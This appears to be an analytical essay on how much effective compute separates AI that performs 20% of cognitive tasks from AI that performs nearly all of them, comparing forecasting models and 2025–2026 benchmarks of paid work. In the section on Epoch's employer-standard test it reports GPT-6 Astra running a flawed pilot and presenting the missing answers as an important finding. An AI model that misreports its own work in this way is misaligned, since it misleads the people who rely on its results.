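E is effective compute, E₅₀ is the amount at which AI can do half the tasks, and v is how quickly automation increases with effective compute. Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, so going from 50% to 73% of tasks takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. He describes his inputs as "basically educated guesses", drawn from other models and from asking around. David Rein, one of the people he consulted, would raise the lower limit to 2.1.

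Solving the formula for compute gives the distance between any two shares, a and b:

orders of magnitude = (1/v) × [ln(b / (1 − b)) − ln(a / (1 − a))] / 2.303

For the stretch from 20% to 99%, the bracket is 4.60 + 1.39 = 5.98. The table shows the distance for several end points, including a middle value of 2.85 for 1/v:

| Stretch of tasks | 1/v = 1.5 | 1/v = 2.85 | 1/v = 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
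| 20% to 90% | 2.3 orders | 4.4 orders | 6.5 orders |
| 20% to 95% | 2.8 orders | 5.4 orders | 7.9 orders |
| 20% to 99% | 3.9 orders | 7.4 orders | 10.9 orders |
| 20% to 99.9% | 5.4 orders | 10.3 orders | 15.1 orders |

Near the top of Kwa's curve, each tenfold reduction in the remaining tasks takes another 1/v orders of magnitude of compute, and no amount of compute reaches 100%. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on how close to 100% Davidson's "~100%" is. With the middle value of v, a gap of about four orders of magnitude fits the curve only if people may still do roughly a tenth of the work.

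The conversion assumes that tasks in AI research vary in difficulty as much as tasks in the whole economy. AI research tasks probably vary less, since they are only one part of the economy, so a curve for all cognitive work would presumably be flatter and the gap wider. But Kwa chose the curve to be conservative, in part by giving it an endless tail of ever harder tasks.

Kwa's model simplifies a larger one by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the larger model, the logistic curve for coding tasks levels off at 105% instead of 100%, so AI automates the last task at a finite amount of compute. Kwa calls the 105% "somewhat arbitrary", but the choice has a large effect if everything else stays the same. With Kwa's middle value for 1/v, the gap between 20% and 100% of tasks is 5.5 orders of magnitude for a ceiling of 105%, 7.4 for 101%, and 4.7 for 110%.

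Kwa found that the two inputs that most delayed his forecast were 1/v and how quickly further software improvements get harder. He names the relation between effective compute and the automation of real tasks as one of the two main uncertainties about when advanced AI will arrive. Davidson's gap describes the same relation, which was still uncertain after three more years of modelling.

### The length of a coding task

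The AI Futures Project's main yardstick is AI's performance on tests, rather than the share of tasks AI can automate. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) presents extrapolating from these results as better evidence than comparing AI with the brain. The group's first milestone is an Automated Coder, a system that can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. To estimate how much effective compute this takes, the modellers extend the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, and guess what horizon an Automated Coder would need.

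A simple version of the extrapolation converts into orders of magnitude:

orders of magnitude ≈ number of doublings × years per doubling × orders gained per year

METR's estimate of the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 was roughly five hours. Suppose that horizons double every four months and effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year. If an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one working month (about 167 hours), AI is five doublings away, which corresponds to 1.7 orders of magnitude of effective compute. The distance is 2.9 orders if it needs a working year, and 5.1 if it needs a hundred working years. These horizons are illustrations, not the project's own values. The distance is comparable in size to Davidson's gap but measures something different, because it starts from the AI of late 2025 and covers only coding.

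The project's modellers do not assume a steady doubling time. They argue that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length, so the time horizon must at some point become infinite, and that each doubling may be easier than the one before. Kwa objects that the data are not enough to determine how much easier. According to METR, changing this one input can move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thinks time horizon is too poorly defined to settle the matter and that directly measuring how much AI speeds up work would narrow the range more.

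One of the modellers largely accepted this criticism. He replied that the model uses the time horizon only to estimate the compute an Automated Coder needs, and that Bio Anchors or another method could provide that estimate instead. He said the team would have liked to use several methods but ran out of time. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of its inputs have an empirical basis and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

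The paper also judges the older approach more favorably than one might expect. Davidson's model originally predicted full automation in 2040, but the paper reports that updating it for the faster growth of compute and algorithms gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median inputs lead to 2034. These revisions concern how fast AI moves along the scale and provide no new evidence about how long the scale is.

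### The best researcher and the median one

For milestones after the Automated Coder, the AI Futures Project measures AI directly against the spread of human research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The next milestone is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the taste of the top human researcher and makes all other human researchers obsolete.

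Two later milestones use the human range as a unit of measurement. A Superintelligent AI Researcher exceeds the best researcher at an AI project by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher. Artificial superintelligence exceeds the best person at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the gap between that person and the median professional. A narrow human range therefore brings superintelligence closer by definition.

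The human range also affects how fast AI improves. The model assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher, a difference of about 3.1 standard deviations. AI's taste, measured in human standard deviations, rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, and each standard deviation multiplies the value of its research by the same factor. If AI gains k standard deviations for every order of magnitude of effective compute, and the best researcher is R times as good as the median, then research taste grows with this power of effective compute:

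m = k × log₁₀(R) / 3.1

Better taste improves software, which in turn improves taste. Let β be the power by which research gets harder as software gets more efficient. Progress then accelerates through taste alone if m is greater than β. With R at 3.7 and k at 1.2, m is 0.22, which is below the range of 0.3 to 1 that Kwa uses for β in his own model, so taste alone would not accelerate progress. If the best researcher were ten times as good as the median, m would be 0.39, which is enough for acceleration if β is at the low end of that range. A wide human range makes takeoff faster in this model because a given improvement in skill is worth more. The older argument expected a fast takeoff because the range was narrow, but it concerned the effort it takes to cross the range, not how much more the people at the top accomplish.

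Nobody has measured the 3.7 as researchers have measured reaction times or brain volumes. Kwa doubted that the rule holds far outside human experience, since it implies that a researcher nine standard deviations above the median would have ideas about 50 times as good. A member of the project answered that the full model includes limits that slow the growth. He added that a survey with 12 responses supports a constant factor within the human range, but advised taking it "with a huge grain of salt". Kwa also suspected that the very best people contribute more than their own output, because they set the direction for everyone else. The project had planned a change to account for this but did not finish it in time.

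Direct tests of research taste are at an early stage, and *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* notes how little earlier work there is. It describes TastyBench, a test of whether a model can predict which approaches will yield insights before anyone tries them. The test ranks papers by how quickly they collect citations. Citations also depend on fashion, the fame of the researchers and the size of the field, so a high score would be weak evidence of good taste. Opinions differ widely about where AI stands on this scale. One reader of Kwa's discussion thought that published comparisons of research ideas already put models near the level of a PhD student at a top institution.

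Davidson's later work, done with Houlden at the research organisation Forethought in 2025, examines whether better AI software would lead to ever faster software progress once AI research is fully automated. According to the AI Futures Project, their main evidence is the trend in how efficiently AI systems reach a given level of performance, so the spread of human taste is not the main input. The analysis starts at full automation and therefore doesn't cover the stretch from 20% to 100%.

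### Standard deviations of professional skill

The k in the formula above comes from Ryan Greenblatt's estimate for Redwood Research of about 1.2 standard deviations of skill for each order of magnitude of effective compute. He made the estimate to work out what happens after AI research is fully automated. In his example, better algorithms worth one order of magnitude of effective compute bring three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed, and the gain in skill.

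His evidence includes the exam results of two OpenAI models. He converted each model's percentile among human test-takers into standard deviations and took the difference:

| Exam | GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|
| SAT, reading and mathematics | 0.5 standard deviations |
| GRE, quantitative | 1.0 |
| LSAT | 1.2 |
| GRE, verbal | 1.4 |
| AP calculus | 1.9 |

The average is 1.2 standard deviations, and Greenblatt thinks GPT-4 had 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute. This gives 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations per order of magnitude on average, but the individual exams range from 0.3 to 1.9. The spread of human ability is measured directly, since thousands of people take these exams, but the difference in effective compute is an estimate based partly on the prices OpenAI charged.

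To turn this into a distance, Greenblatt's own example of a profession with two million members is useful. Five standard deviations above the median is just above the best of them:

5 standard deviations / 1.2 per order of magnitude ≈ 4.2 orders of magnitude

Greenblatt also offers a version based on rank, in which each order of magnitude of effective compute improves AI's rank in the profession by a factor of 20. Going from rank one million to rank one would take 4.6 orders of magnitude if the rule held all the way from the median, but Greenblatt applies it only to roughly the top quarter of people.

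Both results are close to Davidson's four, but mostly by coincidence. Davidson's 100%-AI only has to match human professionals, so Greenblatt's distance starts about where Davidson's ends. Greenblatt's calculation also allows for part of the extra compute going into more copies and higher speed, so developers who put all of it into skill would need less compute to cross the distance. The calculation treats ability in one profession as a single quantity, although he expects AI to be radically superhuman at some subtasks by the time it competes with top experts overall.

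For a large AI company, Greenblatt puts the median employee 1.5 standard deviations above the field's median and the few best researchers 4.5 above it. At his rate, crossing these three standard deviations takes 2.5 orders of magnitude. He uses this distance as a unit, much as the AI Futures Project does. If AI took two years to go from the median employee to the best few, five more years at the same rate would advance it by another 2.5 units. He warns that the unit could be unnatural if AI's strengths develop very differently from how people vary.

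A commenter questioned another part of Greenblatt's evidence, that OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3 each gained about one standard deviation on their predecessor. Greenblatt had assumed that compute rose tenfold each time, but he meant compute for reinforcement learning, which was at first a small part of the total. If a model's ordinary training uses 10 units of compute and reinforcement learning rises from 1 unit to 10, the total rises from 11 units to 20, or about a quarter of an order of magnitude. Gaining one standard deviation from that increase would mean gaining nearly four per order of magnitude, and the distance from the median professional to the best would shrink to about 1.3 orders. The reverse may apply once reinforcement learning makes up most of the total, because a tenfold increase in it then raises total compute nearly tenfold.

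### How long a text can pass for human

Matthew Barnett's 2023 framework has an end point but no threshold for partial automation. He asked when AI would become transformative, which he defined by consequences such as world output rising 30% above its previous peak. To estimate the training compute this requires, he drew on Epoch's Direct Approach. Its premise is that a model can stand in for a person on long tasks if a judge would have to read a very long text before noticing that a machine wrote it. Scaling laws predict how closely a model's text will match human text for a given amount of training, and so how much an ideal judge would need to read to tell the two apart.

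The method requires an estimate of how much slower real judges are than an ideal one. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* takes this factor from an internal poll, which had a median of 53 and 15th and 85th percentiles of about 10 and 290. Epoch calls it perhaps the most subjective input, because there are no reliable data on trained judges. If the remaining mismatch with human text falls with about the 0.15th power of compute, as the Chinchilla results imply, moving from 10 to 290 changes the required compute by more than nine orders of magnitude. The poll concerns human ability, but not the spread between weak and outstanding people.

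Epoch AI treats the framework's result as a soft upper bound. A critic of Barnett's forecast thought the distribution was far too high because developers would find better ways to train AI than pure imitation of people. He considered about four orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-4 reasonable, while the framework suggested around ten. Barnett replied that he had never treated the framework's figure as his own view. He had adjusted it downwards and centred his estimate on 10^32 FLOP using 2023 algorithms, give or take three orders of magnitude. That is about seven orders of magnitude above GPT-4, or 2.3 more jumps the size of the one he saw between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

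If transformative AI is equivalent to 100%-AI and GPT-4 could perform less than 20% of tasks, Davidson's gap is at most seven orders of magnitude. A gap of four orders would then put 20%-AI at 10^28 FLOP. Another critic pointed out that the first AI to count as general might be superhuman in some respects, subhuman in others, and expensive to run, so years could pass before it changed the economy. Barnett's forecast obscures this possibility because it has no start point. He answered that the forecast's long tail allowed for such delays, but the tail doesn't show how uneven the AI's abilities would be.

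### The conversions side by side

The table uses each model's default or central value where there is one. The conversions for time horizon and Kwa's curve depend on the assumptions stated above.

| Model | Start and end of the distance | Link to effective compute | Main value and its origin | Orders of magnitude | Spread of human ability as an input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | 20% to about 100% of cognitive tasks | gap chosen directly | 10,000 times; judgement from several comparisons | 4 | yes, in the IQ comparison; partly measured |
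| *GATE* | 10% to 100% of labour tasks | straight line in the logarithm of compute | 0.55 of the remaining distance; judgement | 4.5 to 5.9 from Davidson's start point | no |
| METR (Kwa) | share of AI research tasks, never 100% | logistic curve | 1/v from 1.5 to 4.2; educated guesses | 3.9 to 10.9 from 20% to 99% | no |
| AI Futures, coding | current time horizon to Automated Coder | trend in time horizon | horizon needed; guess informed by test results | 1.7 to 5.1 for one working month to 100 years | no |
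| AI Futures, research taste | Automated Coder to best researcher and beyond | standard deviations rise with the logarithm of compute | best researcher 3.7 times the median; not measured directly | no direct equivalent | yes |
| Forethought | full automation of AI research onwards | returns to software research | trends in algorithmic efficiency; data | no equivalent | not the main input |
| Redwood Research (Greenblatt) | median professional to the best | 1.2 standard deviations per order | exams, contests, Go and brain size; data and judgement | 4.2 | yes; measured for exams |
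| Barnett (2023) | no start point; ends at transformative AI | length of text that passes for human | 10^32 FLOP; model output adjusted by judgement | at most 7 | no; uses a poll about human judges |

The models with a distance comparable to Davidson's don't use the human range, and those that do use it mostly apply it to a later stage. Greenblatt's exam data are the best measurement in the table, but they can't show how much easier the easiest fifth of paid work is than the hardest. GATE and Kwa's model rely on judgement for that difference as much as Davidson did.

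The rows are also not independent evidence for a wider gap, because the models draw on earlier work in common. GATE shares Davidson's brain-based requirement for full automation and cites his report to support its own fraction. Kwa took values from earlier models, and the AI Futures Project follows Davidson and Epoch in splitting research into tasks. Models related in this way can agree because they share the same mistaken guess.

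Kwa wanted to test his model on the years before 2026, but AI had automated so little research before 2025 that there was almost nothing to test it on. He suggests several ways to measure the slope of automation from now on. As new models appear, researchers could repeat the same controlled trial of how much AI speeds up work. They could also count how many kinds of task AI takes over each year, or give older models the jobs that people now give to newer ones.

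## What measured automation says about the gap

When Davidson chose four orders of magnitude for the gap, AI did so little paid work that he had nothing to test the number against. By November 2026, one system could complete two fifths of a set of real freelance projects well enough to satisfy a client, and the two largest AI start-ups reportedly had combined revenue of more than $100 billion a year. Checking the gap directly requires two figures for each of several AI systems, both still hard to estimate: the effective compute used to train the system, and the share of cognitive tasks, weighted by pay, that it can readily perform.

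### From training runs to 2020-FLOP

xAI's Grok 4 had the largest training run of 2025 with a published compute estimate. Epoch AI put it at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 170 times the run that Davidson cited in 2023. Converting this to 2020-FLOP means multiplying by five years of software progress, so the result depends heavily on the yearly rate. The last column below gives the share of tasks from the curve in Davidson's model, which puts 20%-AI at 10^32 and 100%-AI at 10^36.

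| Software progress per year | Over five years | Effective compute (2020-FLOP) | Compared with 20%-AI | Share of tasks on Davidson's curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | about 240 times | about 10^29 | 2.9 orders below | well under 5% |
| 6 times | about 7,800 times | about 4 × 10^30 | 1.4 orders below | about 5% |
| 16 times | about a million times | about 5 × 10^32 | 0.7 orders above | about a third |

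The lowest rate comes from Epoch AI's 2024 study of algorithmic progress in language models, which found that the compute needed for a given performance halves roughly every eight months. The middle rate comes from later Epoch AI work that puts the results of many benchmarks on a single scale. The highest is one of the figures in Aaron Scher's analysis on the forum LessWrong. It measures catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to match an existing system falls. Developers who are catching up can copy methods that already work and train on the leading models' output, so they may well reduce the compute they need faster than the leaders do. Applying the catch-up rate to a frontier training run therefore probably overstates its effective compute.

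The highest and lowest results are 3.6 orders of magnitude apart, nearly as much as the gap. The same training run could be hundreds of times too small for 20%-AI or already larger than it requires. The uncertainty grows with each year of software progress, reaching 4.4 orders of magnitude after six years.

Most of this uncertainty comes from using 2020 as the baseline. Because the gap is a ratio, comparing two recent systems cancels out the baseline. Over a single year, growth rates of 3x and 16x differ by only 0.7 orders of magnitude. Testing successive systems on the same tasks is therefore much more informative about the gap than placing one system on Davidson's scale.

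A system's score on a set of tasks also depends partly on how much compute its users use to run it, which an estimate of training compute leaves out. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger.

### Scores of 74%, 30% and 4%

OpenAI's GDPval is the most ambitious attempt to sample paid work. Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay. Workers in these 44 occupations earn a combined $3 trillion a year. Professionals averaging 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. For 220 of them, other experts compared AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which, although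 they could sometimes recognize a model's work by its writing style. They rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the first round, as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time.

In February 2026, Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared GDPval with two other tests of paid work. APEX-Agents covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, introduced, consists of projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients. The best scores could hardly have differed more:

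| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the tasks | written by experts | written by experts and made harder for AI | real freelance projects |
| Usual output | text and office documents | short text answers | designs, 3D models, video, audio |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Judge | human experts | AI with a checklist | human experts |
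| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

If these scores are read as shares of cognitive work, the first two put AI past Davidson's start point and the third puts it far short. Much of the difference comes from the kind of work tested, since AI was still much weaker at images, sound and 3D models than at text. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* gives another reason, that GDPval's detailed instructions suit AI better than the vague briefs freelancers get from clients. This is less convincing as an explanation of the whole difference, because Brand and Burnham found that both tests supply the necessary information and little else. The Remote Labor Index also handicapped the first systems it tested by giving them an hour per project and few of the programs they needed.

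None of the three scores is a share of cognitive tasks. GDPval leaves out physical work, proprietary software, communication between people and anything that depends on unwritten knowledge. Its tasks also specify exactly what to produce, which office workers often have to work out for themselves. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse with less context. A system could score 100% on GDPval and still be unable to do most of the work in any of those 44 occupations.

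The measured automation rate also depends on the judge. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI judge that opens the files and decides whether a client would accept them. Its developers tuned it to agree with human judges on older models. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted only 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and untextured, which a judge could only notice by opening the 3D file.

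### Freelance projects, from 2.5% to 41%

The Remote Labor Index is the most useful of these tests for studying the gap because it has measured performance on the same kind of work through a large change in AI ability. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes a set of 240 projects from 23 fields, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours and cost clients more than $140,000. The score is the share of projects on which human judges rate the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

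| Date | Best system | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | best agent at launch | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figure comes from a ranking reported in the Dutch news article *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026). The top-ranked system accounts for much of the jump. Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3%, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%.

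These scores allow a rough estimate of how quickly ability rises with effective compute. The calculation is not from any of the sources, and it borrows the S-shaped curve from Kwa's model:

1. The odds of success rose from 0.026 (2.5%) to 0.70 (41.3%), an increase of 3.3 in their natural logarithm.
2. If physical training compute grew tenfold every two years and software improved threefold a year, effective compute grew by about one order of magnitude in that time.
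3. Each unit of log-odds therefore took about 0.3 orders.
4. Going from 20% to 99% takes 6.0 units, which comes to 1.8 orders of magnitude.

Using the second-best system instead of Fable 5.2 gives an estimate of 2.5 orders of magnitude. If software improved 16-fold a year, the two estimates would rise to 3.1 and 4.3.

This range runs from about two orders of magnitude to slightly more than Davidson's four, but it covers only freelance projects, and there are two reasons to think it is too low. First, part of the rise in scores came from better test conditions. By July, the Center for AI Safety was giving each system up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI to criticise its drafts. Without the gains from these conditions, the curve would be flatter and the gap wider. Second, the projects are more alike than cognitive work in general. All are digital and self-contained,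 with output that a judge can look at or listen to.

Even within this set, abilities are uneven. Scale Labs reports that the early successes were mostly sound effects, separating voices from music, logos, advertisements, written reports and data retrieval. Welingelichte Kringen says that projects with many files that must agree with one another, such as a 3D model of a house, are among the hardest. If the last few kinds of project need much more compute than the curve suggests, we can't tell from the early rise (2.5% to 41.3%).

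### Why a longer time horizon doesn't give a share of tasks

METR's time horizon has a longer record than any of these tests, but by 2026 it had reached the limit of what METR could measure. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A system that can do a month's work and one that can do three days' work could therefore get similar results, and forecasters who extrapolate the time horizon have to guess what happens beyond that point.

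Duration is also a poor measure of difficulty outside software, and longer tasks wouldn't solve that problem. When the Center for AI Safety tried the method on the Remote Labor Index, success rose slightly as projects got longer for people. The models still couldn't transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Mertens and colleagues had found a similarly weak relation between length and success in text-based work. So a system with a horizon of 16 hours can't do every task that takes people less than 16 hours, and the horizon alone doesn't show whether it can do 2% of the economy's tasks or 20%.

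### An employer's standard

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks from the work of Epoch AI's own staff, such as designing graphics and planning research, and judged the results as they would an employee's. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

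Meeting 65% of the requirements doesn't put a model 65% of the way to automation, as one failure shows. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Someone who knows the subject has to catch a mistake like that, which means much of the human work remains.

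In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the test in November with six models, including the two newest, and none met the standard. Fable 5.2 is also the system that completed 41.3% of the freelance projects.

The score of zero is partly due to how the tasks were selected. Hong and colleagues had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops each task once AI has mastered it, AI will always fail the tasks that remain. But the result also fits Davidson's argument about practical barriers. If most of Epoch's tasks are about equally close to an acceptable standard, they could all become ready to hand over to AI within a short time, and the gap between partial and full automation at Epoch is small.

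### Which measure is closest to "readily perform"

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to Davidson's condition for a single piece of work. It uses a client's standard, and the cost of AI can be compared with the real prices of its projects. Its July round set a limit of $150 per project for Fable 5. At a success rate of 15.8%, a firm that spent the full amount every time would pay about $950 for each acceptable result, compared with the average of about $600 that clients had paid for the projects. At a success rate of 41.3% and the same limit, the cost would be about $360. That is below the average price but above the median of $200, and it doesn't include the cost of checking which results are acceptable.

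Cost can therefore decide whether a system counts as automating a task, even when ability is the same. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at about 5% of the cost per task. If that holds in ordinary use, some tasks that AI could already do became profitable to hand over without the best system becoming more capable.

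None of these tests covers Davidson's other condition, which allows organisations up to a year to adapt. The Remote Labor Index bases its project instructions on briefs that clients wrote for human freelancers. A design firm with a year to prepare could standardise its briefs, build templates and give AI only the kinds of project it does well, so the index may understate what AI can readily perform in the kinds of work it covers. Epoch's test is better evidence for tasks that are part of a larger job, but it covers only five kinds of work at one small research organisation.

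Converting 41.3% into a share of all cognitive tasks also requires knowing how much of the world's cognitive work resembles these projects. If AI could do nothing else, the share would be about 4% if a tenth of cognitive work, measured by pay, resembled them, and about 20%, Davidson's start point, if half did. Both fractions are invented, and nobody has measured the real one. *Takeoff speeds report* says Davidson's percentages are "mostly not straightforwardly measurable, at least not today", and three years of new benchmarks haven't changed that.

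### Half a trillion dollars for each percentage point

Davidson offered a way to measure automation without a benchmark, through its effect on world GDP. He estimated that AI would add about $500 billion a year for each 1% of cognitive tasks it automated, far more than the whole AI market was worth when he wrote.

Revenue has grown a great deal since then. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. In September Axios reported, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's was near $70 billion. Together that makes

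$135 billion / ($500 billion per 1% of tasks) ≈ 0.27% of cognitive tasks

Doubling the figure to account for all other AI companies would still leave it near half a percent. AI at Davidson's start point could add $10 trillion a year, about 74 times these two companies' revenue.

However, the yardstick refers to value added to GDP, and revenue can be far below that. Suppose AI completes a $600 design project for $150. The AI company's revenue then understates the automated work by a factor of four. Competition increases the difference by lowering prices. OpenAI cut the price of its main model by 20% in November, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) also announced a price cut. Some revenue instead overstates the automated work, because it pays for things nobody was doing for a wage in 2020.

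Revenue also lags behind what AI can do because it depends on the work organisations have already handed over, not the work they could hand over if they made it a priority, and most have other priorities. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because firms had to change their procedures and governments had to change their rules. The 0.27% is best read as a rough indication of how much work AI has taken over so far. It is compatible with AI that can readily perform 2% or 10% of tasks.

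### Automation inside an AI company

The lag should be shortest where the people who build AI also use it. Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work* reports that Claude, under human supervision, led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic measured this itself, using its own models as raters.

According to the blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR made an outside estimate in November that AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. Under Davidson's limits for the speed-up, 1/(1 − x) and [1/(1 − x)]^3, where x is the share of tasks, a factor of 1.9 gives a share between 19% and 47%, and a factor of 3 gives one between 31% and 67%. Anthropic's 26% is within the first range. The agreement is loose because the ranges are wide and Davidson's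 limits leave out the chips that experiments need, but it suggests that AI research has passed or is near the 20% mark.

That doesn't put the whole economy at 20%, since in Davidson's example AI automates 40% of AI research by the time it can do 20% of all tasks. Applying the same ratio to the range of 19% to 47% would put the economy at roughly 10% to 24%, dozens of times the revenue-based estimate. Halving the range is little more than a guess, though, and Anthropic's staff have unusual skill and motivation to reorganise their work around AI.

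### Telling two orders of magnitude from six

The best test would follow the share of tasks as effective compute rises. Davidson's curve keeps its shape when the gap changes, so it predicts how much a tenfold increase in effective compute should achieve:

| Share of tasks at the start | After ten times more, gap of 2 orders | Gap of 4 orders | Gap of 6 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 31% | about 15% | about 11% |
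| 20% | about 57% | about 38% | about 32% |

Fairly crude measurements are enough to distinguish a gap of two from a gap of six, but not a gap of four from a gap of six. The horizontal distance has to be measured in effective compute rather than years, because AI that speeds up its own development would cross even a wide gap quickly.

Researchers could get these figures by testing several models that one developer had trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. This would remove software progress from the comparison, along with the 3.6 orders of magnitude of uncertainty it causes. Researchers would need to give every model the same running budget and the same fixed set of tasks, sampled in proportion to pay, and keep tasks in the set even after AI has mastered them.

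Current benchmarks are moving away from this design. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that choosing fields by their share of GDP is a mistake, because AI's effects are so uneven and many tasks aren't worth the price of the best models. Their test leaves out government and real estate and concentrates on fields such as chip design, biology and finance. This is a good way to compare frontier models, but measuring the gap requires the omitted fields too, since the hardest tasks may be among them.

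A steep rise at the start wouldn't establish how wide the gap is, because the end point depends on the hardest tasks. If a system with more than 100 times the effective compute of one at the 20% level still can't do some substantial kind of paid work, the gap is wider than two orders of magnitude. Ruling out a gap of six orders would require AI that can do practically everything after a much smaller increase. Until then, the most informative cases are tasks on which models have made no progress. A narrow gap becomes more likely if success on those tasks starts to rise with each new system, as it did on freelance projects after the first few percent, and a wide gap becomes more likely if success stays at zero through two or three further orders of magnitude.

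Revenue is a weaker test of the gap's size. On Davidson's curve, going from 5% to 20% of tasks takes 0.7 orders of magnitude of effective compute if the gap is two orders of magnitude, and 2.1 if it is six. If effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, the value AI could add would rise from $2.5 trillion to $10 trillion in about eight months with the narrow gap, or about two years with the wide one. Few firms could reorganise within eight months, so revenue would fall far behind AI's ability if the gap were narrow. But it would also fall behind if the gap were wide and firms were slow to reorganise.

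Testing "readily perform" exactly as Davidson defined it would mean giving organisations a year to adapt their work to a particular system, then counting the tasks they had handed over. Effective compute would grow by about an order of magnitude during that year. If the gap is two orders of magnitude, AI could be halfway from 20%-AI to 100%-AI before the first result came in.
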